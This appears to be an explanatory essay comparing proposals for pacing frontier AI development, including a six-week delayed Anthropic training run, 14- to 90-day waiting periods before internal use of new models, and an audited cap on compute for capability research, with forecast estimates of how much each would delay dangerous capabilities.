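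Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, only about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay.

The delay is short mainly because Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop its research. Its researchers and agents can keep working with the models they already have. If the new model would have made research 6 percent faster, six weeks without it would set research back by about two and a half days. The forecasters' model is more complicated, but this example shows how a long pause can cause such a short delay.

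The delayed run can also use what researchers discover in the meantime. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as one estimate cited earlier suggests, six weeks of research would let Anthropic train an equally good model with about 12 percent less compute. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls such stored-up progress an "algorithmic overhang" and therefore prefers delaying the use of a new model to delaying its training.

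Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This doesn't contradict the forecast, because a company can give up a large part of its lead over competitors without greatly changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. The six weeks may also be valuable if Anthropic uses them to fix security problems it would otherwise have left in place.

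A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might spend the time and compute on the later stages of training instead. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that had roughly the same loss after pre-training. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, one of those later stages. Chips can also move between uses quickly, as OpenAI's experience in August 2026 showed.

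A proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has the same weakness. Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits, based partly on pre-training loss, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that such a limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and give them time to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limit would help, but less than other measures.

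### What would make a delay larger?

A delay has more effect if it applies to every new model and to the use of AI in research. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to make future models more capable. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of several such measures:

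| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pre-training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| No more than 15 percent of compute for making AI more capable | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

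Waiting periods have a larger effect because they slow the feedback loop. Each model starts helping with research later, so its successor arrives later too, and the delays add up. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is still limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. They used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their results don't independently confirm the group's estimates.

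Lifland assumed, generously, that the 60- to 90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. A company that could exempt small improvements might avoid much of the delay by releasing many of them in a row.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the cap on compute. Companies would have to report how they use their chips, and independent auditors would check the reports. Chips above the cap would go to serving customers and to safety research. Because pre-training, reinforcement learning and experiments all need compute, a company could not escape the limit by moving chips from one to another.

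How much a cap would slow progress depends on which side is right in the dispute about compute described earlier. Someone who doubts that a shortage of compute could stop an intelligence explosion should also doubt that a cap would delay one for long.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, favor combining a cap with a waiting period if politics allows, because a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period brings more of its benefit later. Larsen and Dean expect that even a year's delay would probably not prevent a catastrophe by itself, and would use the year to establish a more lasting agreement.
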